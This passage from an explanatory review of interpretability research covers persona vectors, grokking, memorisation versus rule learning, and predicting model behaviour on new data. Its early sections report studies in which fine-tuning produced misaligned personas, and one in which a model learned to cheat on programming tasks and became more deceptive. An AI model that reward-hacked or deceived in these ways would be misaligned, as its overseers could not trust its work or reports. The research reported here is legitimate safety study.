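Some of Beckmann and Butlin's other evidence fits better with a persona vector being an ordinary input than a gateway. They describe a study in which Gilg and colleagues examined a direction that indicates how much a model prefers a task. The direction is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email in the model's usual persona, but strong for phishing in an "evil" persona. The same direction seems to track preference in both personas, though its values differ. Beckmann and Butlin suggest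 in a footnote that personas may largely share the same circuitry, which a persona vector then adjusts. If so, the vector changes what a shared circuit computes, and "gateway" is perhaps not the best word for it.

Researchers would have to trace the later circuits to decide between these versions. If personas select circuits, some components should be active only in the malicious persona, and they should be able to produce malicious answers when activated directly. If personas adjust shared circuits, mostly the same components should be active in both cases, but with different values. The experiments on persona vectors described here mostly measure the final answers, which could be the same either way.

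### When a behaviour spreads

If a persona subspace is a common cause, bad advice about cars and bad advice about money can strengthen the same state, and the change will appear wherever the model uses that state. But the spread of a behaviour isn't enough to show a common cause. Nadaf describes an alternative in which fine-tuning changes many directions that help with the narrow task, and some of them also happen to affect other behaviour.

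There is some evidence for this kind of general drift. Nadaf measured how far the first step of training moved the model towards a fixed set of misaligned answers. In direction alone, a step on ordinary chat pointed slightly more towards those answers than a step on insecure code. The difference between insecure code and the same code with an educational framing was consistent, but only about 7% as large as what they had in common. Any test for a common cause therefore needs a comparison with harmless training data.

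The internal state can also change without the behaviour appearing. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but the misalignment score stayed at 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A plausible explanation is that the state has to reach a certain strength before it changes the answers, much as flipping one bird detector moved the log-odds without changing the decision. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% for misalignment, but its latent was more active and it had become more deceptive, which the misalignment score did not capture.

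The form of the training data also matters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misalignment latents, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same material clearly changed their behaviour. A story about a villain can activate a persona in a model, but training on the story may not make the model more likely to answer as that persona.

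For sycophancy, the important question is which behaviours will change together. If praise is separate from agreement, a developer who trains a model to stop flattering people shouldn't expect it to correct their mistakes more often. If false and genuine agreement share a feature, training a model to disagree with false claims may also make it reject true ones. An evaluation containing only false claims would show an improvement without revealing any new errors on true claims.

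A model's arithmetic can generalise to new problems without any of this, because its existing heuristics may cover numbers it has never added before. It can also fail on only some kinds of problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons work for sums written in symbols, in words and in code. Suppose that, in the invented example, the heuristic for last digits responded only to numerals. If asked to add thirty-six and fifty-eight, the model would give an answer between 90 and 98 but usually get the last digit wrong. Its addition would have failed to generalise to sums written in words, even though two of its three heuristics still worked.

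## Whether one part of a network can generalise separately from the rest

Anyone who says that a feature generalised although the model did not assumes that the feature can be separated from the rest of the model. The two bird detectors in the example were separate by construction. The parts of a trained network may not be separable, because they share neurons and layers. A single mechanism that works on some inputs and not on others could look like one part working while another fails.

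The clearest evidence on both sides comes from small networks that learn to add.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With seven numbers, from 0 to 6, 5 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind most language models, on modular addition with 113 numbers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

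The network soon got every training pair right, but it kept failing on the other pairs until it had trained for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Its accuracy on them then rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the finished network. The network places the numbers on a circle, much as GPT-2 does with the days of the week, and adds them by rotation. With seven numbers, each step round the circle is 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2.

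The network works with sines and cosines instead of the angles themselves. If $w$ is the size of one step, it can combine two numbers $a$ and $b$ using the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar one for the sine. For 5 and 4 this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. Each possible answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer:

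| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles with different step sizes, $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

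### A rule that forms while the answers are still wrong

Researchers can use these five key frequencies to separate the algorithm from everything else in the network. When Nanda and colleagues wrote the finished network's output scores as a sum of waves and removed all the waves that the algorithm doesn't use, the loss fell by 70%. They also found ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Removing just these raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

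They then applied the same idea to earlier stages of training, with two measures:

- Restricted loss keeps the key frequencies and removes the others. It is low if the trigonometric algorithm can do the task by itself.
- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and keeps the others, and they measured it on the training pairs. It is low if the network can answer those pairs without the algorithm, which means from memory.

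| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The middle row is the clearest known case of a part generalising before the whole network does. For about 8,000 epochs the trigonometric circuit grew and the network relied on it more and more, even for pairs it had memorised, yet the network's answers to unseen pairs stayed wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this to noise from the memorised solution. There are 112 wrong answers and only one right answer, so even modest noise will often give a wrong answer the highest score.

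Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, eventually removed the noise. The trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised solution needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to answer the unseen pairs.

This result relies partly on hindsight, since Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network. Someone watching the network at epoch 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. Treating whatever remains after removing the key frequencies as memorisation is also an assumption. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise isolates the generalising circuit by projecting the output scores onto trigonometric directions, and states only as a hypothesis that this circuit and a memorising one are all that matter for the loss.

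If memorising the training data and learning the rule are separate processes, a network with less room to memorise should still learn the rule, perhaps sooner. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from this expectation and restricts the architecture to leave fewer ways to fit the training pairs without the trigonometric algorithm.

### Memories that depend on the rule

The best evidence against a clean separation comes from Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*. They trained small transformers on data in which 5% of the answers were deliberately wrong. To fit these examples a network has to memorise them, while for new examples it has to learn the rule. They used two tasks:

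- Adding two four-digit numbers, with 40,000 training examples. One of them gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so addition couldn't help to produce it.
- Answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data stated that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the right answer is Helen. The wrong answers were other people chosen at random.

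The finished networks did almost perfectly on the correct training examples, the wrong ones and new questions. They learned in the opposite order from the modular addition network. By step 4,000, the addition network gave the correct sum for nearly all the examples with wrong labels, although it had never seen those correct sums. It began to memorise the wrong labels only after step 5,000.

For the examples with wrong labels, the finished network also still partly computed the correct sum, then replaced it with the memorised answer. Du and colleagues applied the network's final readout to earlier layers and looked at the first digit of the answer. On these examples, layer 2 gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. By layer 3 the figures were about 0% and 100%. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network completed the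 sum with almost perfect accuracy.

This could still be two separate mechanisms, with one overruling the other. To test this, Du and colleagues estimated which connections between components matter for new questions and which matter for memorised wrong answers. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the memorising circuit often contained the generalising one. This overlap is weaker evidence for addition than it seems, because the memorising circuit there took up a very large share of the network's connections, and a circuit that large would contain much of almost any other.

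Their interventions are more convincing. In the question about Adam, Drew is the bridge between the two facts. A network that has memorised a wrong answer to the whole question can give it without identifying Drew. Du and colleagues removed the information about the bridge person from the activations at one layer at a time, until a linear probe could identify that person less than 10% of the time. This harmed answers to new questions most, but it also made the memorised wrong answers substantially less likely, especially at layer 2. They removed a random direction as a control. The memorised answers therefore depended on identifying the bridge person, which is a step in the rule.

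The dependence is weaker in the other direction. For the addition task, Du and colleagues replaced a layer's neuron activations with those from a copy of the network saved before it memorised the wrong answers. The memorised answers mostly disappeared, but performance on new sums hardly changed. In one neuron important for remembering 6108, memorisation had lowered the activation for that sum from 2.07 to 0.18 but left the neuron's general activation pattern the same.

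Removing attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, had mixed results. In the two-hop task, removing any of the main heads badly damaged the rule and did less harm to the memories. In the addition task, removing the heads that read the thousands digits mostly harmed the rule. Removing those that read the hundreds digits harmed the memories about as much, but had only a mild effect on the rule.

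So the memories need the rule to work fully, but the rule can work without them. The rule could therefore generalise separately, though the replacement activations came from an earlier copy of the network, which researchers studying an ordinary model may not have. The two studies may differ because of the order of learning. Du and colleagues' networks already had a rule to build on when they began to memorise, but the modular addition network memorised first. Training networks on the same task in both orders would test this.

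### What theory says about learning rules and exceptions together

A model can learn a rule and its exceptions without having a separate circuit for each. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a simple mathematical case in which each input is a random list of $d$ numbers. A fixed linear rule determines the input's label with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and a coin toss determines it otherwise. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random, and the model has to reproduce those random labels while applying the rule to new inputs.

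A linear classifier can't do both well. If it learned the rule exactly, it would get about half of the coin tosses wrong. Farné and colleagues therefore turn to kernel regression, which predicts a label by comparing the input with every training example. Let $\rho$ be the similarity of two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For a large class of these methods, only two numbers matter, and the comparison can take the form

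$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

The first term lets the model learn the rule, and the second lets it store the exceptions. If $d$ is 10,000, two different inputs typically have a similarity $\rho$ of about 0.01, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001 and the second term almost vanishes. But when a training example is repeated, its similarity with itself is 1, and the second term has its full effect. The second term therefore acts as a separate memory for each training example and contributes little on new inputs, while the first term combines weak evidence from all the examples.

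The balance between the terms matters. If training minimises the squared error, the best balance is

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

This balance is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 1.45 when 20% are. At this balance, the learner recalls every exception and also applies the rule as well as any of these methods can with squared error. A larger second term makes it learn the rule less well. With a smaller one, it can still learn the rule equally well, but only with a penalty on large weights that makes it forget some exceptions. In one case with 10% random labels, the lowest error on new inputs was 20.8%, close to the 20.1% minimum for any method.

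These formulas hold in the limit of very large inputs and datasets. Farné and colleagues derived them with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually reliable but not fully rigorous. The methods also use fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its own.

To see what difference learned features make, they trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with 1,228 randomly labelled cars among the 6,144 training images. They then froze each network and refitted its last layer with penalties of various strengths, as in the readout test. With random features, the readout that was best at cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the best readout still got every car label right. But this version is easier than the mathematical model in one respect, because the exceptions are all cars and a network can tell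 them apart from the animals. In the mathematical model, the exceptions can't be told apart from the other examples.

Good performance on both rules and exceptions doesn't show that a network has a separate part for each. In kernel regression, both terms use the same learned weights but differ in how they respond to familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Right steps and a wrong combination

A model can also fail when each of its parts seems to work. Suppose a language model can correctly name Adam's mentor, Drew, and the person Drew has a crush on, but gives the wrong answer when asked who Adam's mentor has a crush on. If a probe can decode Drew's name from the activations on the combined question, the first step has worked. The model's correct answer to the direct question about Drew shows that it can do the second step as well.

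Du and colleagues' two-hop task shows that the first step can be present even when the final answer is wrong, and removing the bridge person shows that the network uses that step. But the network had learned those wrong answers from its training data, and it combined the facts correctly for new questions. The task therefore shows how a memorised answer can override the one the network would get by combining facts, but it doesn't explain why a model might fail to combine them.

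One possible explanation is that the model identifies Drew too late to look up his crush. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and the layers that store facts about Drew may already have run. Du and colleagues did find that the two-hop task needed more layers than addition. A four-layer network reached only 68% on new questions when 10% of the training answers were wrong, and the main experiments used eight layers.

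Another possibility is that the first step represents Drew in a form the second step can't use. The second step may have learned to respond to the state that the written name "Drew" produces, which could differ from the state that results from working out Adam's mentor. Each step would then pass a test by itself, but the first would give the second an input unlike any it learned from.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by copying activations. If the model answers correctly after they copy the state for Drew from a late layer to an earlier one, timing was probably the problem. If that fails, but inserting the state produced by the written name at the same layer corrects the answer, the form of the state is the more likely cause.

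Natural failures are harder to study because a model may never have combined the facts. Du and colleagues mention that Yang and colleagues could not determine whether large language models combine facts in this way, because the models' training data may contain shortcuts. If Adam and Helen often appear in the same texts, a model could answer "Helen" without identifying Drew. A right answer is then no evidence that either step works, and the model may get other questions wrong only because it has no shortcut for them.

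### Right answers from fragmented parts

In the opposite case, the whole network gives the right outputs but has no single part that corresponds to the rule. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that this is common. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split one concept into several disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts, and to mix those pieces with unrelated ones. For example, a model would have a fractured concept of counting if it used one mechanism to count bricks and another to count apples. The concept would also be entangled if the kind of object interfered with the counting.

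Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Each neuron's activity across all positions also forms an image, which makes the internal steps easy to see. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull.

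The two skulls look identical, but the networks generate them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the final output. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network opens the mouth or makes the skull wink, while similar changes in the trained network distort the whole picture.

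Kumar and colleagues also looked at activations along directions that don't line up with single neurons, and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder network still varied in meaningful ways. This makes it less likely that the trained network has equally tidy features along those other directions, although it doesn't rule out every possible way of describing the activations. The researchers chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and have released all the others.

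More seriously, these experiments don't measure generalisation to new inputs. The network trains on every pixel position in the picture, so there are no unseen positions to test. Changing the weights, however, affects the skull networks differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree under intervention. Kumar and colleagues plausibly argue that fracture would harm generalisation where training data is sparse, but the skull networks don't test this.

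### Whether the skull networks resemble language models

Kumar and colleagues use what they call an imperfect analogy, in which a picture represents everything a language model can do and each pixel is one input. A language model learns from very varied texts and can't store a separate mechanism for every case, so it would benefit more from reusing what it learns. The two skull networks also differ in more than their training method. People chose among variants of the Picbreeder network over many generations, which may have favoured networks whose small changes produce sensible pictures, while the second network only had to match a finished image.

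Modular addition is a counterexample to any strong form of the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues trained their network by gradient descent on a single fixed objective, and it learned the same algorithm for all the pairs. Kumar and colleagues claim only a tendency, and say other ways of using gradient descent might produce less fracture.

The evidence from language models is mixed. The arithmetic heuristics described earlier look fractured, since different neurons work on different sums, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to the same subject in many languages. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3's ability to add up objects depended on what the objects were. They accept that such signs of fracture may fade in larger models, but point out that the fracture itself could persist inside. That is possible, so good behaviour can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires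 looking at the internals.

Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that these systems often track real regularities, but that their competence tends to consist of many locally reliable fragments. Many networks use the ReLU function, which divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Freeborn rightly says that this doesn't settle whether their competence is fragmented, since many small linear pieces can together follow one smooth rule. That depends on whether the pieces keep following the rule on new inputs.

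If a skill is fractured, the question of whether the feature generalised may have no single answer. The mechanism for counting bricks could work on larger piles while the one for apples fails. Researchers who had studied only bricks would then be mistaken if they extended their correct finding about that mechanism to counting in general.

### Observations that would show a part is separable

A few observations would together make a good case that a part can generalise by itself:

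- The part works alone. Researchers replace everything else with values that carry no information about the input, and the part still produces the right answers on new data.
- The rest works without the part. Removing it takes away the ability it is supposed to provide and leaves other abilities, such as recalling memorised answers, mostly intact.
- The boundary is fixed in advance. Researchers choose the part before they see which choice gives the best result on the new data.
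- The part can use what the network gives it. It works on the states that earlier layers produce for new inputs, as well as on states that researchers insert.
- A random part of the same size doesn't do as well.

In the finished modular addition network, the rule works very well without the memories. Getting the memories to work without the rule is harder, even in this network. Excluded loss rose during the middle of training, which means that the network was already losing the ability to answer its training pairs without the trigonometric circuit. In Du and colleagues' networks, damage to the rule also damaged the memories. For predicting behaviour on new data, though, it matters more that the rule can work without the memories than the reverse.

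## Whether knowing a model's features predicts its behaviour on new data

If features are the right units for understanding a network, knowing them should let us predict when the whole model will succeed or fail on new inputs. This is a harder test than explaining behaviour already observed, because researchers must make the prediction before checking the answers. They have tried it using causal variables, attention patterns that may play no part in the computation, and the shape of a whole layer's activations.

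### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang and colleagues, whose price task appeared in the section on causal variables, tried to predict which of a language model's answers were wrong. They worked mainly with the chat version of Llama 3 8B, on five tasks. For each task, they made two kinds of new input by changing something that shouldn't affect the answers of a model that solves the task systematically, and picked changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

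| Task | Familiar inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price lies between two limits | 96% | Another currency sign: 91%. Typing errors: 80% |
| Give the name that a sentence doesn't repeat | 98% | Chinese names: 83%. Reworded prompt: 71% |
| Name the country a city is in | 90% | Another language: 86%. Misleading examples: 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | Other option labels: 60%. A distracting extra option: 55% |
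| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | 97% | Longer passages: 96%. Reworded prompt: 92% |

A prediction method scores each answer, and a good method scores right answers higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

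### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Suppose somebody asks whether a £7 item costs between £5 and £10, and the model answers yes. Call the algorithm's two variables $P$ (the price is above the lower limit) and $Q$ (it is below the upper limit). The researchers' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model's "yes" came from these variables:

1. Take familiar questions that the model answered correctly, and use distributed alignment search to find the subspaces for $P$ and $Q$.
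2. Choose one of these questions for which $P$ is false and $Q$ is true, such as whether a $6 item costs between $8 and $12. The model answers no.
3. Run the model on this question again, but give $P$ the state it had for the £7 question. If that state stands for "true", the answer should change to yes.
4. Repeat the swap with other familiar questions, and do the same for $Q$.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy for this one £7 question, the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. A low score suggests the model reached its "yes" in some other way, which makes the answer less trustworthy.

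Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps at prediction time. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar questions to read the value of $P$ from its subspace, and use the probability of the most likely value as the score. If that probability is 98% for one question and 55% for another, the model's answer to the second question is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older approaches. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the words of its own answer. The other trains a linear probe on examples of right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt. They also trained the same kind of probe on the subspaces for the causal variables and on background information outside them. The table gives the AUC-ROC for four of the ten kinds of new input.

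| Method | Currency sign | Chinese names | City prompt in another language | Distracting option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first words | 0.631 | 0.767 | 0.874 | 0.770 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.627 | 0.607 | 0.808 | 0.694 |
| Probe on background information | 0.556 | 0.541 | 0.812 | 0.698 |
| Probe on causal variables | 0.693 | 0.806 | 0.910 | 0.694 |
| Value probing | 0.777 | 0.611 | 0.691 | 0.774 |
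| Counterfactual simulation | 0.856 | 0.997 | 0.939 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of new input, and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Tests on familiar data would not have shown this advantage. On familiar price questions, the last-token probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 against 0.907), but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency sign changed.

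In the city task, the advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence grew as the inputs became harder. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country, and the model had to name the country of a city somewhere else. When the examples were in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence predicted its errors about as well as counterfactual simulation did (scores of 0.903 and 0.932). When they were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.693, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

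Some of the gain comes from the method rather than the choice of features. Value probing also uses the causal variables but was much less reliable. One likely reason is that a linear classifier tends to be most confident far from the boundary between values, so a state unlike any familiar one can still get a high score. The fairest comparison of features uses the same probe in different places. The probe on causal variables outperformed the one on background information for seven of the ten kinds of new input, often by a wide margin, but scored lower on reworded name questions (0.665 against 0.749).

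### What the method needs to know

Counterfactual simulation requires an algorithm for the task, which creates a dilemma. Suppose the unfamiliar currency sign makes the model treat £4 as more than £5. The state for $P$ is then wrongly "true", the model wrongly answers yes, and every swap is consistent with that answer. Researchers who infer the values of $P$ and $Q$ from the model's answer can't detect this error. If they instead work out the correct values from the question, they already know the right answer and don't need to predict whether the model got it right.

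So the method is most useful when researchers understand only part of the computation. Nobody has a complete algorithm for answering exam questions about law and algebra, but the questions are all multiple-choice, and the model has a variable for the position of its chosen option. When Huang and colleagues used this variable to predict errors, it did slightly worse than confidence on familiar questions (0.785 against 0.810) and slightly better on questions with the distracting option (0.810 against 0.770). The benefit was much smaller than in the tasks with a known algorithm.

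Huang and colleagues also found that some states in earlier layers had almost exactly the expected causal effect when swapped, but were poor predictors of whether the answer was right. They suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. For example, a model that always identified the item's price correctly could still go wrong when comparing it with the limits.

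### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted the behaviour of whole models instead of single answers. They trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of parentheses into two classes. Every training string was either properly nested, like `(())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like `(()))`, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The new strings had equal numbers of each in the wrong order, like `())(`, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

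All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On new strings, 66 of them followed the counting rule every time, while 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with a single layer, accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. That rule would misclassify about a quarter of the familiar strings, so these models must have used something else on those. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they trained on.

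To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. In `())(`, the number of opening parentheses minus closing ones after each character is 1, 0, −1 and 0. The third position is a violation, because the count never goes below zero in a properly nested string. They called a head hierarchical if its attention from the final token separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

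Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

Li and colleagues then tested the predictor on models they had not used to fit it. The AUC-ROC here is the probability that the predictor ranks a model that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't.

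| Information used | Training settings seen before | Training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models are available for comparison, knowing how a model was trained is more useful than looking inside it. When the training settings are unfamiliar, knowing them is almost useless, but the internals still help. However, general statistics unrelated to nesting, such as the size of the largest attention weight, predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. Understanding what the heads respond to therefore added no predictive power in this test.

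A similar but weaker relationship held in 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For "The cat that can't swim can climb", a model might move the first auxiliary verb to the front ("Can't the cat that swim can climb?") or, correctly, the main one ("Can the cat that can't swim climb?"). Both rules gave the same result on all the training sentences. The presence of an attention head that attended to the main verb on familiar sentences predicted use of the correct rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly used the correct rule. The published figures imply that about 67% of all the models did, so knowing that a model has the head improves the forecast only modestly.

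### Why a sign need not be a working part

To test whether the hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, Li and colleagues also ablated the attention patterns, making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that attended to violations in the new strings then followed the rule less often, as we would expect if the heads help to implement it. But some hierarchical heads attend to violations only when the string ends with more closing than opening parentheses, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Models with these "sign-matching" heads followed the rule more often after the ablation, so the heads had interfered with the rule despite being associated with it.

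This can happen if the rule and the heads have a common cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still won't prevent one. The training that leads a model to the nesting rule may also produce sign-matching heads as a by-product. The correlation is then enough to forecast the model's behaviour, but changing that behaviour requires finding the part that produces it.

The way the heads were classified weakens the parenthesis result as an example of forecasting. Ablation strengthened the nesting rule in models whose heads were sign-matching on new strings, but a forecaster would have only the heads' behaviour on familiar strings. When the researchers classified heads by that behaviour, ablation tended to weaken the rule for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones. Many of the heads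 that made the forecast possible may therefore have contributed to the nesting rule after all.

The question-forming models are a cleaner example, because ablating the predictive heads changed how often the models used the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average, and didn't change their behaviour on familiar sentences at all. Backup heads could have hidden some effect, but there is no sign that the models relied on the heads that predicted their behaviour.

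A sign reliably predicts behaviour only while their common cause stays the same. The score for hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar training settings, so the correlation partly depended on how the models were trained. The forecaster has the same problem as the bird classifier that relies on the background, except that its examples are whole models.

### The shape of a whole layer

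In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) treat an image classifier's activations in the layer before the output as clouds of points, with one cloud for each class of images. They don't try to identify individual features. They compare their approach to a doctor measuring cholesterol, which can indicate a risk before anybody understands the mechanism.

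Two of their measures describe these clouds. Effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud varies, giving more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and is low when the network has compressed the clouds in ways that don't make them easier to separate. Both appear in a formula for how many dimensions are needed to tell the classes apart:

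$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

Here $P$ is the number of classes, $D$ the effective dimension, $\Psi$ the utility and $R$ the spread of each cloud relative to its centre. $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection leaves the classes linearly separable at least half the time. With two classes, $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, reducing $D$ from 10 to 8 lowers $N_{\text{crit}}$ from 11.1 to 8.9, so a lower effective dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate.

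Chou and colleagues trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with many different training settings. All the networks were at least 88% accurate on those classes. The researchers then froze the networks and fitted a new linear readout for other classes. Networks with lower effective dimension and utility tended to do worse on the new classes, whereas accuracy on the original ten was a weak and inconsistent predictor. A plausible explanation is that the networks that did worse had discarded differences between images that didn't matter for the original classes but did matter for the new ones.

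Next, they applied this to 20 published image-network designs, each available in two versions trained on ImageNet. Version 2 always had the higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that a version would do better on nine other datasets if both its dimension and its utility were clearly higher. In one RegNet model, for example, version 1 had a dimension of 11.06 and version 2 had 8.60. Version 2 was about three points better on ImageNet, but with new readouts it scored 40.6% at classifying types of car, compared with 53.9% for version 1.

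The two measures clearly favoured one version for 14 of the designs, and 92 of the resulting 126 predictions (73%) were right. Chou and colleagues report 37% for predictions based on ImageNet accuracy. However, version 1 did better in most of these comparisons, and according to the published results, always choosing it would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases (67%). The measures did better than this rule only because they correctly favoured version 2 for one design. They did provide information, since nobody could have known in advance that version 1 would usually do better, but 14 designs are too few to show how reliable the measures are. Other geometric measures and combinations scored between 62% and 76%, so there is no strong case for these two in particular.

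A more basic limitation is that these predictions concern a readout test, not the model's own answers. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks' own answers on images of familiar classes with added noise, fog or blur-like damage, ordinary test accuracy predicted the results best.

### What the studies compare

The three sets of results don't compete directly, because they predict different things.

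| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Causal variables | Attention patterns | Class clouds in one layer |
| What the researcher needs | At least part of an algorithm, and the new inputs without their answers | Many similar models whose behaviour on new data is known | Labelled familiar images, and earlier evidence that the measure works |
| What it predicts | Whether one answer is right | Which rule a model follows | Which model's activations suit new classes |
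| Where it was tested | Five tasks, mainly one language model | Small transformers on two artificial tasks | Image classifiers |

Counterfactual simulation also differs in that it requires running the model on the new input. It can therefore flag a doubtful answer, but it can't predict in advance how the model will perform in a new environment. The attention patterns and the cloud measurements come from familiar data alone, which makes prediction from them harder.

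### Whether behavioural testing predicts better

A sceptic could reasonably say that the best way to predict a model's behaviour is to observe more of it. With 200 labelled examples of the new data, researchers can estimate the model's accuracy with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, without any theory of features. Testing a parenthesis model on a few strings like `())(` would also show which rule it follows much more reliably than examining its attention heads would.

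A model's outputs can be informative even without labels. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models generalise better between arithmetic formats when the same internal units are active for both. But the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers, explained at least as much of the variation in correctness as the shared circuits did. Entropy's advantage was clearest in the lower-resource formats, where a prediction would presumably be most useful. The circuits still added information that existing techniques did not.

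Behavioural testing works less well when nobody knows which inputs to try. All the parenthesis models behaved almost identically on familiar strings, and the rule based on the first symbol would have been hard to guess from their answers. Labels can also be unavailable, and rare failures may not appear in a small sample. The model's confidence helps when labels are missing, but in the city task it became less reliable as the model began to make more mistakes.

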